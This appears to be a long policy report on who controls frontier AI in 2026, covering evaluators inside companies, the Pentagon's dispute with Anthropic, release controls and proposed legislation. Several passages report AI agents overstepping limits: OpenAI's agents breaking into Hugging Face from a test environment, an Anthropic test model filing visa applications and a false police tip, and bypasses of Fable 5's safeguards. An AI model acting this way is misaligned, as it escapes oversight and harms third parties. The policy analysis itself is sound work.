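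Anthropic's security also failed in October, though not where it matters most. Researchers at Cathedral, a security start-up, said their AI agents had entered Anthropic's business systems through another company's software in under 12 hours and reached salary records and internal messages. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion that exposed some customers' contact and account details. According to eSecurity Planet, it said the agents had not reached model weights, source code or customers' conversations with Claude. Anthropic accused Cathedral of overstating the risk and breaking the rules of Anthropic's programme for rewarding people who report flaws. Cathedral replied that it had followed research standards.

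The agents got only into business systems, so the episode is weak evidence of how well Anthropic guards its weights. It does show that a company that takes security seriously can be breached through a supplier's software. According to Constantin, Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems by late November. Fixing that many is impressive, but it also means that a company valued at over a trillion dollars had been operating with those weaknesses.

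### Scoring companies on their promises

It is easy to pick individual episodes that favour either side. Scoring every company on the same criteria makes this harder. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies, such as testing models before release, guarding model weights and reporting what models can do. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani turned the commitments into detailed criteria and scored 16 companies on what each had publicly disclosed.

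OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was 53%. The companies did worst on securing model weights, where the average was 17% and 11 of the 16 scored zero. A zero means that the company had published nothing that met the criteria. It may still guard its weights, and companies have sensible reasons not to describe their defences to thieves. But a promise that nobody can check gives the public little assurance, and theft of weights is one of the risks where a voluntary system most needs to provide it.

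The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for tighter control of AI, publishes an AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, it collected evidence on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling very advanced AI. A panel of outside experts then graded eight companies. Anthropic and OpenAI each received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, xAI, Z.ai, Meta and DeepSeek a D, and Alibaba a D−. No company scored above a D for existential safety, which covers preventing loss of control.

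These grades are a year old and predate everything that Anthropic and OpenAI did in 2026. They also depend on the panel's standards, which are stricter than the law's. The ranking is more useful than the letter grades because it shows large differences between companies that are all under private control. Ownership alone therefore does not determine how carefully a developer behaves. Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, later signed the statement against Anthropic, which his institute had ranked first. His signature is consistent with the ranking if even the best company falls far short.

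Lists of incidents are unfair to open companies, because a company that reports its accidents looks more dangerous than one that keeps quiet. Scorecards based on public documents favour those same companies, because a company earns no marks for what it doesn't disclose. Better evidence has to come from people who can inspect a company directly, without relying on what it chooses to publish.

### Evaluators inside the companies

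Anthropic began to allow this in October 2026, when it gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Their job, as Amodei described it in September, is to check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help judge how models behave during and after training. OpenAI followed in November with four organizations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire.

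| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Who has access | Six METR staff, with less access for other evaluators | Four organizations, each within an agreed scope |
| Can they publish? | METR can, and Anthropic has no veto. Other evaluators have narrower rights | Yes, independently |
| What can the company remove or delay? | It can require narrow redactions | It can redact confidential information and ask for delays |

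How far these arrangements can be trusted depends on the redactions. A company could stretch the meaning of "narrow" and "confidential", and readers of a redacted report cannot judge whether it did. An evaluator could embarrass the company by objecting publicly or resigning, but would then lose its access.

METR's work at Anthropic has produced an estimate that outsiders could not have made themselves. After reviewing internal data and interviewing staff, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before, though it would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update*). It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the current speed-up. Because of METR's estimate, all of the forecasters at the AI Futures Project moved their expected date for fully automated AI research to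 2027.

That finding alarmed people who worry about self-improving AI, but it would not have troubled Anthropic's investors. The arrangement has not yet faced the harder case in which METR wants to publish something that would drive away the company's customers. Even then, METR could only inform the public. It cannot stop a training run the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can shut down a reactor, and either company could end the access it granted.

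## How the US government used its power over AI companies in 2026

Evaluators such as METR need an AI company's invitation to work inside it, but the US government does not. In 2026, the government challenged two rights held by private developers. First the Pentagon tried to gain the right to direct how the armed forces use Claude. Then the White House and the Commerce Department took much of the developers' control over releasing new models. The government did not buy or seize a company in either case. This kind of change, in which state control grows through contracts, rules and pressure while ownership stays private, is called soft nationalization.

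### The dispute over military use of Claude

At the start of 2026, the Pentagon relied on Anthropic alone for AI on its classified systems. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, later said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor", according to Washington Technology's *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*. Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* reports that the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", including the most sensitive military and intelligence work. Anthropic ruled out using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

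The two sides therefore disagreed only about legal uses that Anthropic would still refuse. That category is larger than it sounds, because AI makes it cheap to do things that lawmakers never thought practical, such as watching every surveillance camera in the country at once. The Pentagon also had reason to worry, because an army that depends on one supplier's software during a war cannot easily accept that the supplier may refuse a request. Todd Blanche, the acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company".

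When the talks failed, President Trump ordered federal agencies to cut ties with Anthropic. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, then designated the company a supply-chain risk, which bars its products from US defence work. The designation went well beyond cancelling a contract, since a firm that makes aircraft parts for the Pentagon, for example, could no longer use Claude on that job.

### Two designations and two courts

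Anthropic filed two lawsuits, both alleging illegal retaliation. One, in San Francisco, challenged a designation under Section 3252, a law that lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive systems if an adversary might use that supplier for sabotage. Anthropic filed the other directly with the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, to challenge a second designation under a different statute.

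In late March the San Francisco court issued a preliminary injunction that temporarily stopped the administration from enforcing its ban on Claude, but on 8 April three judges of the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the other designation while they considered the case. In reasoning quoted by MeriTalk, a trade publication, they held that a limited financial loss for one company mattered less than keeping judges from managing how the military obtains vital technology during an armed conflict. They accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, but found no evidence that the designation had discouraged it from speaking. They also agreed to hear the case quickly.

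The result was a partial ban. Anthropic could not win Pentagon contracts, and defence contractors could not use Claude in their Pentagon work. Other federal agencies could still use Claude, and contractors could still use it in their other work.

On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the San Francisco court ruled that the Section 3252 designation was unlawful. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its speech, and the Fifth Amendment's guarantee of due process by penalizing the company without first giving it a chance to respond. She wrote that national security is "not a blank check to punish and retaliate against government critics", and that a supplier does not become a potential adversary by asking awkward questions or insisting on particular contract terms.

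Lin gave heavy weight to two pieces of evidence. Pentagon officials had publicly complained about Anthropic's "arrogance", which would be an odd complaint if they were worried about sabotage. The Pentagon had also kept trying to work with Anthropic after the designation, and Lin thought nobody would do that with a company they suspected of sabotaging its software.

Lin's ruling is a better guide to the Pentagon's motives than the D.C. Circuit's because she had more evidence and was deciding whether the designation was legal. The appeals judges were deciding, during a war, which side would suffer more from a months-long wait.

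After Lin's ruling, Michael announced that Anthropic "is still a designated Supply Chain Risk", according to Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*. That can be true even if the Pentagon obeys the ruling, because Lin left the second designation to the D.C. Circuit. Axios expected the government to appeal her ruling.

### What the Pentagon gained

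Within a day of the Pentagon's break with Anthropic, OpenAI agreed to provide AI for classified systems. In May the department announced agreements with eight AI companies to put their models on its classified networks, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI* (2026). Michael said the Pentagon would "never again" depend on a single model.

These contracts dealt with the dependence that had made Anthropic's refusal alarming, and the Pentagon could have signed them without the designation. Lin herself noted that nobody disputes the Pentagon's freedom to choose its suppliers. The designation added only a punishment. The D.C. Circuit had asked only whether Anthropic itself had stopped speaking out, but the designation also worried other companies. In April, a contracting industry source told Nextgov/FCW, a government technology news site, that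 firms feared losing work over past decisions or public statements, however well they did the job.

The armed forces responded to Anthropic's refusal by buying AI elsewhere, but the refusal may have influenced the rules a little. A presidential memorandum in early June prohibited the use of advanced AI for "unauthorized or unlawful" surveillance, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*. But a ban on unlawful surveillance adds little to existing law, and it still allows the legal surveillance that Anthropic had tried to exclude.

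### Executive Order 14409

The dispute over releases began with Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic had withheld from the public in April because of its skill at finding software flaws. In early May, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release (*Big Tech companies agree to share AI models with US government*, Washington Examiner, 2026). Trump was due to sign an order on the subject later that month, but he postponed the ceremony because he feared the policy would weaken America's technological edge. He signed it less than two weeks later, on 2 June, according to Fortune (2026).

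The full text is in the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave officials 60 days to set up a voluntary process, which works as follows:

1. Officials develop a classified benchmark of how well AI models can attack and defend computers, and set a threshold on it.
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the military agency that intercepts communications and breaks codes, decides whether a model passes the threshold, after consulting other officials. A model that does is a "covered frontier model".
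3. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it goes to "trusted partners", organizations that receive it early.
4. The developer and the government choose those partners together.

In the text, the 30 days end when the model goes to trusted partners, though many accounts describe them as a wait before public release. The text sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model to themselves, so the government could stay within its 30 days while the public waited much longer.

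The threshold also covers only the danger from hacking. A model that could help someone make a biological weapon, or that ignored its developer's instructions, would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

The order also requires officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered models where appropriate. This addresses a weakness of Anthropic's programme for Mythos Preview, whose named partners were mostly large companies. Officials must also set up a clearinghouse to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes. Companies have little commercial reason to prioritise rural hospitals, which is an argument for involving the state.

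Katherine Forrest, a lawyer at Paul Weiss, points out in *When Models Are so Capable They Can't Be Released* (2026) that the public may never see the benchmark, because it is classified. Some secrecy makes sense, since companies might try to game a test they knew about, as Siméon Campos, who runs an AI start-up, told Axios. But the government could keep the questions secret and still publish what the test covers and the score needed to pass. The order does not require it to publish either.

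The order also contains a disclaimer that nothing in its section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing or advance approval. This protects developers less than it appears to, because it limits only what officials may do under that section and leaves their powers under other laws unaffected. Under a standard closing clause, nobody can enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue an official for ignoring the disclaimer.

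Developers also had practical reasons to take part. In *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues advised clients that the order has no penalties for companies that stay out, but that these companies might find it harder to win government contracts or become trusted partners.

### The letter of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two new models. Mythos 5 went only to selected organizations. Fable 5, the public version, had safeguards that blocked its use for hacking and passed some sensitive requests to an older model. Officials had told Anthropic this release would be the first test of the new order, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*.

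Within days, experts at Amazon found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. Three days after the release, Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent Anthropic a letter imposing an export control that required a licence before any foreign person could use either model, inside or outside the United States. The rule covered even Anthropic's foreign employees, as Reed Albergotti reported in *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026).

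Anthropic could not reliably tell which of its customers were American, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter would have let any American keep using Fable 5, including a criminal who knew the bypass. An export control is a poor tool against misuse by people outside the company because it restricts users by nationality.

Anthropic and the government negotiated for about two and a half weeks. Lutnick then wrote that their work together had "yielded significant progress", and Mythos 5 became available again to a limited group, according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies*. Fable 5 was still unavailable then. By early September, Anthropic was selling a successor, Fable 5.1, to the public.

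The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary applications for export licences, but they did not review the Commerce Department's letter to Anthropic. It was an "is-informed" letter, which privately tells one company that it needs a licence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House hearing in July that the law did not require a review (S&P Global, 2026). The Commerce Department could therefore take two of the world's most capable models off the market without publishing a rule or getting another department's agreement.

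### Was Anthropic reckless?

A senior official blamed the export controls on Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the bypass. Anthropic and people close to it dispute nearly every part of the government's account.

| Point in dispute | The government's side | Anthropic's side |
|---|---|---|
| How serious was the bypass? | It opened up the full hacking ability of the more advanced model | It exposed a few minor flaws, already known, that other public models could find without a bypass |
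| Did Anthropic refuse to fix it? | Yes, because Amodei did not consider it a serious risk | No. The first call gave no details, only a request to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes |
| Could officials reach the company? | Amodei was said to be at a wellness retreat and unavailable | There was no retreat, and executives were in touch within 15 minutes |
| Was China a reason? | Partly. Officials suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos | The White House never raised this in talks about the bypass |

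Much of this information comes from unnamed people with an interest in the outcome. Anthropic's technical point is the easiest to test, but it may not settle the matter even if it is correct. A demonstration that finds only minor flaws shows that the safeguards failed, but not the worst a skilled attacker could do after bypassing them. Five other companies testing the release had also bypassed the safeguards, so the result was probably not a fluke.

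The government's account also has a weakness, because officials gave different reasons. The adviser David Sacks and the unnamed officials emphasized the bypass and Anthropic's attitude, while Albergotti's source added the suspicion about China. Kessler told the House that the decision rested on the government's own assessment of the risk and "wasn't based on a phone call". He would neither confirm nor deny a report that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised the matter with the White House. Amazon sells computing power to AI companies and makes its own models, so its warning may have been both accurate and self-interested.

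A short suspension was defensible given what officials knew. It meant a few weeks of lost sales and work if the bypass was minor, but may have prevented attacks on thousands of organizations if it was serious. The procedure is harder to defend. Anthropic itself said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent, fair process set out in law and based on technical facts.

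### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The next company affected was OpenAI, which announced GPT-5.6 on 26 June after showing the government its plans and the model's abilities. At the government's request, it first gave access to a small group of trusted partners and told officials who they were. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news" and said he had planned to open access to everyone that day. Officials approved a broad launch on 8 July, according to *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress.

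The wait lasted 12 days, much less than the voluntary process would have allowed. OpenAI had to wait even though its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife had given $25 million in 2025 to a political committee aligned with Trump, which also counts against the idea that the administration was simply pursuing an old enemy. But the government sent OpenAI a request before its launch and Anthropic an order after its launch. That difference may reflect favouritism, or only that OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic and went to the government first.

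### A framework that nobody outside can read

Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August but did not publish it. On 9 September a coalition of advocacy groups wrote to Trump asking him to release it (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). In mid-October Conner noted that it was still secret. Outsiders did not know which models it covered, who was allowed to read it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing their models with foreign governments.

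The secrecy makes it hard to judge how the government has handled releases since GPT-5.6. By 18 November, Google had released four models in seven weeks. Four consecutive 30-day reviews would have taken 17 weeks, so either the reviews were shorter, they overlapped, or some of the models fell below the threshold. These explanations have different implications for safety. For example, if officials can check a model in a few days, the process delays companies little but may miss a great deal.

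### Is it a licensing system?

Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democratic Party, argues that the government's steps since April add up to licensing, although no single step does. The government sets a standard, chooses who gets a model early and decides when everyone else may have it, and Congress has passed no law allowing any of this. Conner suggests how a president might abuse such a power. Officials could secretly name the Republican National Committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the Democrats, or hold back one company's model while approving that of a competitor in which the president's family had invested.

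Conner offers these as possibilities and does not claim that either has happened. He also accepts that the export controls may have been justified and that another administration might have done the same. He objects to unaccountable power over releases. He wants Congress to let presidents restrict a model temporarily, with public disclosure and a right to challenge the decision in court.

The best support for his charge came from Kessler. At the July hearing, Ami Bera, a Democrat from California, asked whether the government could make the next company come forward. Kessler answered that his bureau had "tools at our disposal" to restrict a model's distribution, and that developers now knew it could use them on anyone who ignored the order's process. Enforcing the voluntary process this way makes it mandatory in practice.

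This is still not much like reactor licensing. The nuclear regulator publishes its conditions in advance, and a plant's owner can see how other plants have been treated. An AI developer has to guess what officials want, and nothing obliges them to treat two companies alike. Gregory Meeks, the committee's leading Democrat, complained that the administration was making major policy through private letters to single companies. Some of the industry shares the concern. Mark Pincus, who has invested in both OpenAI and Anthropic, told Axios that he supports clear regulation but that "it's hard to build when there's a moving target".

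In mid-June, Sacks defended the export controls on Anthropic as a reluctant response to a safety problem. But about two weeks later, after the request to OpenAI, he warned that the United States was abandoning its strategy of winning the AI race through innovation, and would do so "at our peril". Axios added that American companies might be slowed by limits that Chinese companies did not face. It also reported that Chinese systems had already matched the best American models at cybersecurity in two security evaluations.

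If open-weight models are still six to seven months behind in this area, as Epoch AI estimated for early 2026, a 12-day delay would do American companies little harm. If the two evaluations are right, a delay would harm them more and protect less, because attackers could use a Chinese model in the meantime. Sacks's warning therefore depends on how close the Chinese models are and how long future delays last.

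The sudden shutdown in June may have done more commercial damage than the delay to GPT-5.6. A foreign hospital or bank that builds its systems on an American model now knows that Washington can cut off access overnight. Nobody can switch off a downloaded Chinese model in that way, so these customers have a reason to prefer one.

### The Super Intelligence Force

In the autumn the administration turned from releases to what happens inside the companies. On 29 September Trump signed a two-page document, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, with the heads of six companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and NVIDIA. The signatories accepted four layers of control, as Alessandro Mascellino sets out in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026):

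- internal controls that monitor what a model can do, and stop it from breaking into other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an outside auditor or evaluator who checks them independently
- a committee of independent board members who receive the reports and make sure that problems are fixed

The accord has no legal force. Trump called it "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. He also likened it to a constitution, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). The same article cites a September poll in which 73% of Americans worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm.

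Five days later Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, a task force to carry out the accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its other leaders include Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission, and Emil Michael. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, as Ashley Gold reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (2026). That started a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for working out how the government should handle AI. The task force also asked the president's science advisers for a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity, and control of models.

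*Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The leaders warned all companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification" or a failure to take responsibility, but they did not discuss any new rules at the meeting. Michael is to build a system for companies to report break-ins, bypassed safeguards and similar problems. Early reports would be valuable, since Anthropic took two months to detect and report its false tip to the Philadelphia police. But after Lin's ruling, which named him many times, Michael declared that Anthropic was still a supply-chain risk. A company may hesitate to report its failures to an official who recently treated it as an enemy.

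On 3 December the task force and six companies agreed on dates, which the accord had lacked. The News International's *Trump administration’s latest AI move puts six major tech companies on clock* (2026) lists them:

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team and hire outside auditors |
| 31 December 2026 | Publish a process for stopping models from entering systems in unexpected ways |
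| 31 December 2026 | Draft plans for cybersecurity and biosecurity |
| 31 January 2027 | Set minimum standards for internal controls, and hold a first meeting of the board committee |

A company that misses a deadline faces no stated penalty. It would also choose and pay its own auditor, and an auditor who wants to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Inspectors at nuclear plants, by contrast, are government employees. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that the task force may go further and let the industry set up a body to write its own standards. The nuclear industry's equivalent body was backed by a regulator with the legal power to close a plant.

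### Effects on the four risks

The penalties over military use did almost nothing to reduce the risk of misuse by outsiders, theft or accidents. Lin found no meaningful threat to national security in Anthropic's products, so there was no such threat to reduce. The designation made it more expensive for a company to refuse the government a use of its technology, and refusal is one of the few protections that private ownership offers against abuse of power by the state.

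Government control over releases probably reduced misuse, though only briefly. It kept Fable 5 from criminals for at least two and a half weeks, and gave GPT-5.6's trusted partners 12 days to find and repair flaws before everyone else had the model. But the June letter also set defenders back by taking Mythos 5 away from organizations that were using it to secure their software, including some in allied countries.

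The shutdown's effect on theft and spread depends on whether the suspicion about China is correct, and officials have published no evidence for it. If a China-linked group had access to Mythos, the shutdown ended that access, but the group could have kept what it had already learned, including answers it might use to train its own model. Forrest also notes that acting after a release will not always work. It worked in June because both models ran under Anthropic's control. If Anthropic had published the weights, a letter from the Commerce Department could not have shut the models down.

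The government has been strictest about releases, but the release process addresses accidents less than any other risk. A check before release cannot catch what a model does during development. The worst known accident happened before a release, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face from a testing environment. The accord's internal controls are aimed at this problem, but they are the part of the government's policy that is not enforced.

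Both episodes increased the government's power over the companies, and the checks on that power were uneven.

| Check | Penalties over military use | Control over releases |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | One designation struck down after about six months, and a challenge to another under way | The June dispute ended through negotiation |
| Published rules | Public statutes, which a judge could apply | A public order, with a classified threshold and an unpublished framework |
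| Congress | No part in the decision | Questioned an official five weeks after the letter |

Courts were the most effective check on the government's power, but they were slow. Anthropic could afford to fight for six months, and the Pentagon kept treating it as a risk even after it won. A smaller company might have given in. Courts are also less useful to a company waiting for permission to release a model, because the model would stop being competitive before the lawsuit ended. Such a company has a strong reason to negotiate quietly, as both Anthropic and OpenAI did.

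An administration could also pressure a company to drop its limits on military use by finding fault with the company's next model and delaying it. It would then no longer need a designation that a judge might strike down. Because the standard is secret, the company would struggle to prove that the fault was a pretext. Sacks denied that the Pentagon dispute had played any part in the June decision, and no public evidence contradicts him, but nobody outside the government can check without a published standard.

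## Proposals for changing who controls frontier AI

The Trump administration gained its say over model releases without a vote in Congress. By December 2026, legislators, companies and campaigners had proposed many alternatives, from requiring developers to publish their safety plans to seizing the developers. The proposals differ mainly in how much control they would transfer from companies to the state. Governments have tried few of them on AI, so the arguments rely mostly on law and experience with other industries.

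### Disclosure and audits

Three American states already have laws regulating frontier AI developers. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares them and describes all three as laws about transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. It covers anyone who trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and places its heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework for assessing and limiting catastrophic risk, which is the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it puts lives in imminent danger. The law also protects whistleblowers, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties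 per violation.

New York's RAISE Act, which starts on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois has a similar law, also starting in 2027. From 2028 it will require large developers to undergo an independent audit every year, which no other state does, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster. An auditor could check how well a company guards its model weights.

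The fines are small, since $1 million is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that barely qualifies as large, and far less for Anthropic or OpenAI. The definition of an incident is also narrow. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* compares the California and New York laws with a June 2026 federal draft. It notes that the state definitions generally require actual harm, such as an injury or loss of property, though they also cover a model that deceives its developer to escape control. OpenAI's agents hurt nobody when they broke into Hugging Face, so a duty to report the break-in might have depended on whether they had deceived anyone. The federal draft did not require actual harm, but it left out deception.

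Disclosure laws leave all five control rights with the company. They should make accidents less likely, because officials and other developers can learn from each failure, and audits should expose weak security. Detailed reports could also help a thief, which is why California lets companies redact them. These laws don't slow the race, and a developer can comply by publishing a weak safety plan and following it.

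### Certification in exchange for legal protection

In April 2025, Dean Ball proposed that private bodies, authorized and overseen by the government, certify AI developers that choose to take part. A certified developer would gain protection from lawsuits over what customers did with its models, and a careless certifier could lose its authorization. Ball argues that governments lack the expertise to write good rules for AI and cannot revise them quickly enough.

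Others have adopted the idea of private verifiers but not its voluntary part. Andrew Freedman, head of Fathom, an organization that promotes such verifiers, argues in a statement published by Capitol Releases that "a competitive market of independent verifiers" would work where fixed rules fail. The Foundation for American Innovation adds that verifiers would build a track record, and that no developer wants one that is slow, incompetent or expensive.

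That last argument also implies a risk, because a lenient verifier is likely to be quick and cheap. Credit-rating agencies had the same incentive to be lenient before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the banks' own mortgage securities. The main safeguard is the government's power to withdraw a verifier's licence, which works only if officials can recognize bad testing.

The legal protection Ball proposes is harder to defend because, like the Price-Anderson indemnity, it would remove a financial reason to be careful. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues instead for liability for severe harm, with no blanket protection, so that breaching a developer's other duties has consequences. Ball's protection is narrower than Price-Anderson because it covers misuse by customers but would leave a developer liable for its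 own accidents. So the plan might make accidents less likely while weakening a company's reasons to prevent misuse.

### Licensing and the bills in Congress

CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that OpenAI once openly advocated licensing for powerful models, around the time of the first AI Safety Summit in 2023. Congress took up the subject seriously only in 2026. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a 269-page discussion draft called the Great American AI Act came first, and Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced its core as the FRONTIER Act seven weeks later, on 23 July.

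By early December there were three serious bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up an evaluation system and let the government block dangerous models.

| | FRONTIER (revised) | MONITOR | SAFE AI (discussion draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican |
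| Who tests the models | Independent verifiers | Independent verifiers | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer must satisfy | No binding federal safety standards | Approval before each release | Government safety standards, before internal as well as public use |

None of the three would override stronger state laws, whereas the June draft would have overridden state AI laws. For that reason, Bullock (2026) judged in *Congress Should Do Something* that the draft would do more harm than good, despite calling it the best federal framework so far.

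Placing the regulator in the Commerce Department would put it under the secretary who sent Anthropic the letter of 12 June. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* points out that the July version of FRONTIER created the post of Under Secretary for AI Security in a single line of its definitions and let the commerce secretary fill it. By contrast, the Senate confirms the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, who serve fixed terms. According to AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), a Senate bill of 2025 would have told the Department of Energy to set up a partly classified testing programme within 90 days. That department is used to handling secrets but has a poor record of supervising contractors.

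The bills also differ on whether officials should do the testing themselves. An op-ed in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, favours private verifiers because good tests still have to be invented. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that a market of private verifiers does not exist yet either. It proposes that the government do the testing first and gradually hand it over to approved private bodies. The Institute for Security and Technology adds that government testing could be faster and more independent because there are only about five frontier developers. That small number makes the case for government testing stronger, provided Congress funds enough staff to keep up with releases.

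Jacobs describes the emergency power in SAFE AI as a way to stop models that "pose a serious and immediate danger" (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), Anthropic's draft would set a numerical threshold. The government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. The draft would also let developers pay their own evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results.

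A threshold like this would have turned the June dispute over Fable 5 into a question of fact. If the bypass exposed only a few minor flaws, as Anthropic maintained, the government could not have acted. The drawback is that the danger must be "imminent", and a company automating its own research may create no imminent danger until it is too late to intervene.

The proposals differ in how a developer could contest a block. Under the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner article, a state or federal attorney general would have had to ask a court to stop a deployment. A judge would have heard the developer before the block took effect, but an emergency might not leave time for a hearing. SAFE AI would give the commerce secretary the power to block deployments, and its sponsors promise due process. Under the Administrative Procedure Act, a company can ask a federal court to review an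 agency's final order unless Congress provides otherwise. That would give developers more recourse than they had under the June letter, because export-control decisions are largely exempt from review under the act.

SAFE AI comes closer than any other bill to the common speed limit in Gan's race model. Hashim and colleagues report that it would let the Commerce Department's testing centre limit how fast a developer's capabilities or research inputs grow, and require meaningful human oversight. In effect, officials could forbid fully automated AI research. But most of the bill's other measures would start only 18 months after it passed, and in Gan's model three racing companies reach superhuman science in the same amount of time.

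Licensing should reduce misuse and accidents, and a pacing rule would also ease the domestic race. But licensing also increases the risk of abuse by officials, who could delay a critic's model. Published standards and a right to go to court would reduce that risk, though courts are slow. Campaigners still favor binding rules. In September a coalition organized by Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) asked senators for mandatory independent audits and for standards set by the government rather than the companies.

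### Control without ownership

A government that wants more than a veto over releases can gain control of an AI company in small steps. Officials could demand live data on what the company's systems are doing, station staff in its offices, or require permission before a large training run. They could also vet customers, ration computing power, or insist on a say in who runs the company. Each step can look like ordinary regulation, but together they might move most of the control rights to the state. This soft nationalization is more likely than a new Manhattan Project because it avoids the cost and legal fight of a takeover.

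The US government has already taken powers over companies in other industries. In September 2008 it took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives, while their shares continued to trade. In June 2025 it acquired a "golden share" in US Steel, which gives the president a veto over decisions such as moving production abroad.

The effect on risk depends on which powers officials take. Inspectors and security rules should reduce theft and accidents. Control over who can use the AI and for what does more to increase the risk of abuse of power, especially if it grows through private agreements that no court or legislature examines. A company under heavy state control also loses much of its ability to refuse government demands, as Anthropic refused the Pentagon's, and its managers can blame the government for failures.

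China has gone further. Its leading AI developers are mostly private companies, but since August 2023 providers of generative AI services that can influence public opinion have had to pass a security assessment and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. The regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024. Under a 2024 technical standard, developers should check that a model refuses at least 95% of a set of questions it should not answer. The state also has influence within companies. In 2021, a state-backed investor took 1% of the main Chinese subsidiary of ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and appointed one of the subsidiary's three directors. A 2017 law requires every organization to support state intelligence work.

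Much of this control concerns what chatbots tell Chinese users. The 2023 rules do not cover developers that offer no service to the public in China, and they have not stopped Chinese companies from publishing weights that anyone can download, including those of GLM 5.3. So a state can direct its companies closely and still do little about the misuse and spread of AI, if it cares more about controlling speech and competing with the United States. For Chinese citizens, the risk of abuse of power is high, because no independent court can check the party's power over the companies.

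### Public stakes, national laboratories and expropriation

Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a 50% public stake in the leading AI companies. This would give the public a claim on profits, but its control over the companies would depend on the stake's voting rights. When the US government bought about 10% of the chipmaker Intel in August 2025, it took no seat on the board. The holder of a 50% stake with full voting rights could block any decision that needs a majority of shareholders, but could not pass one alone.

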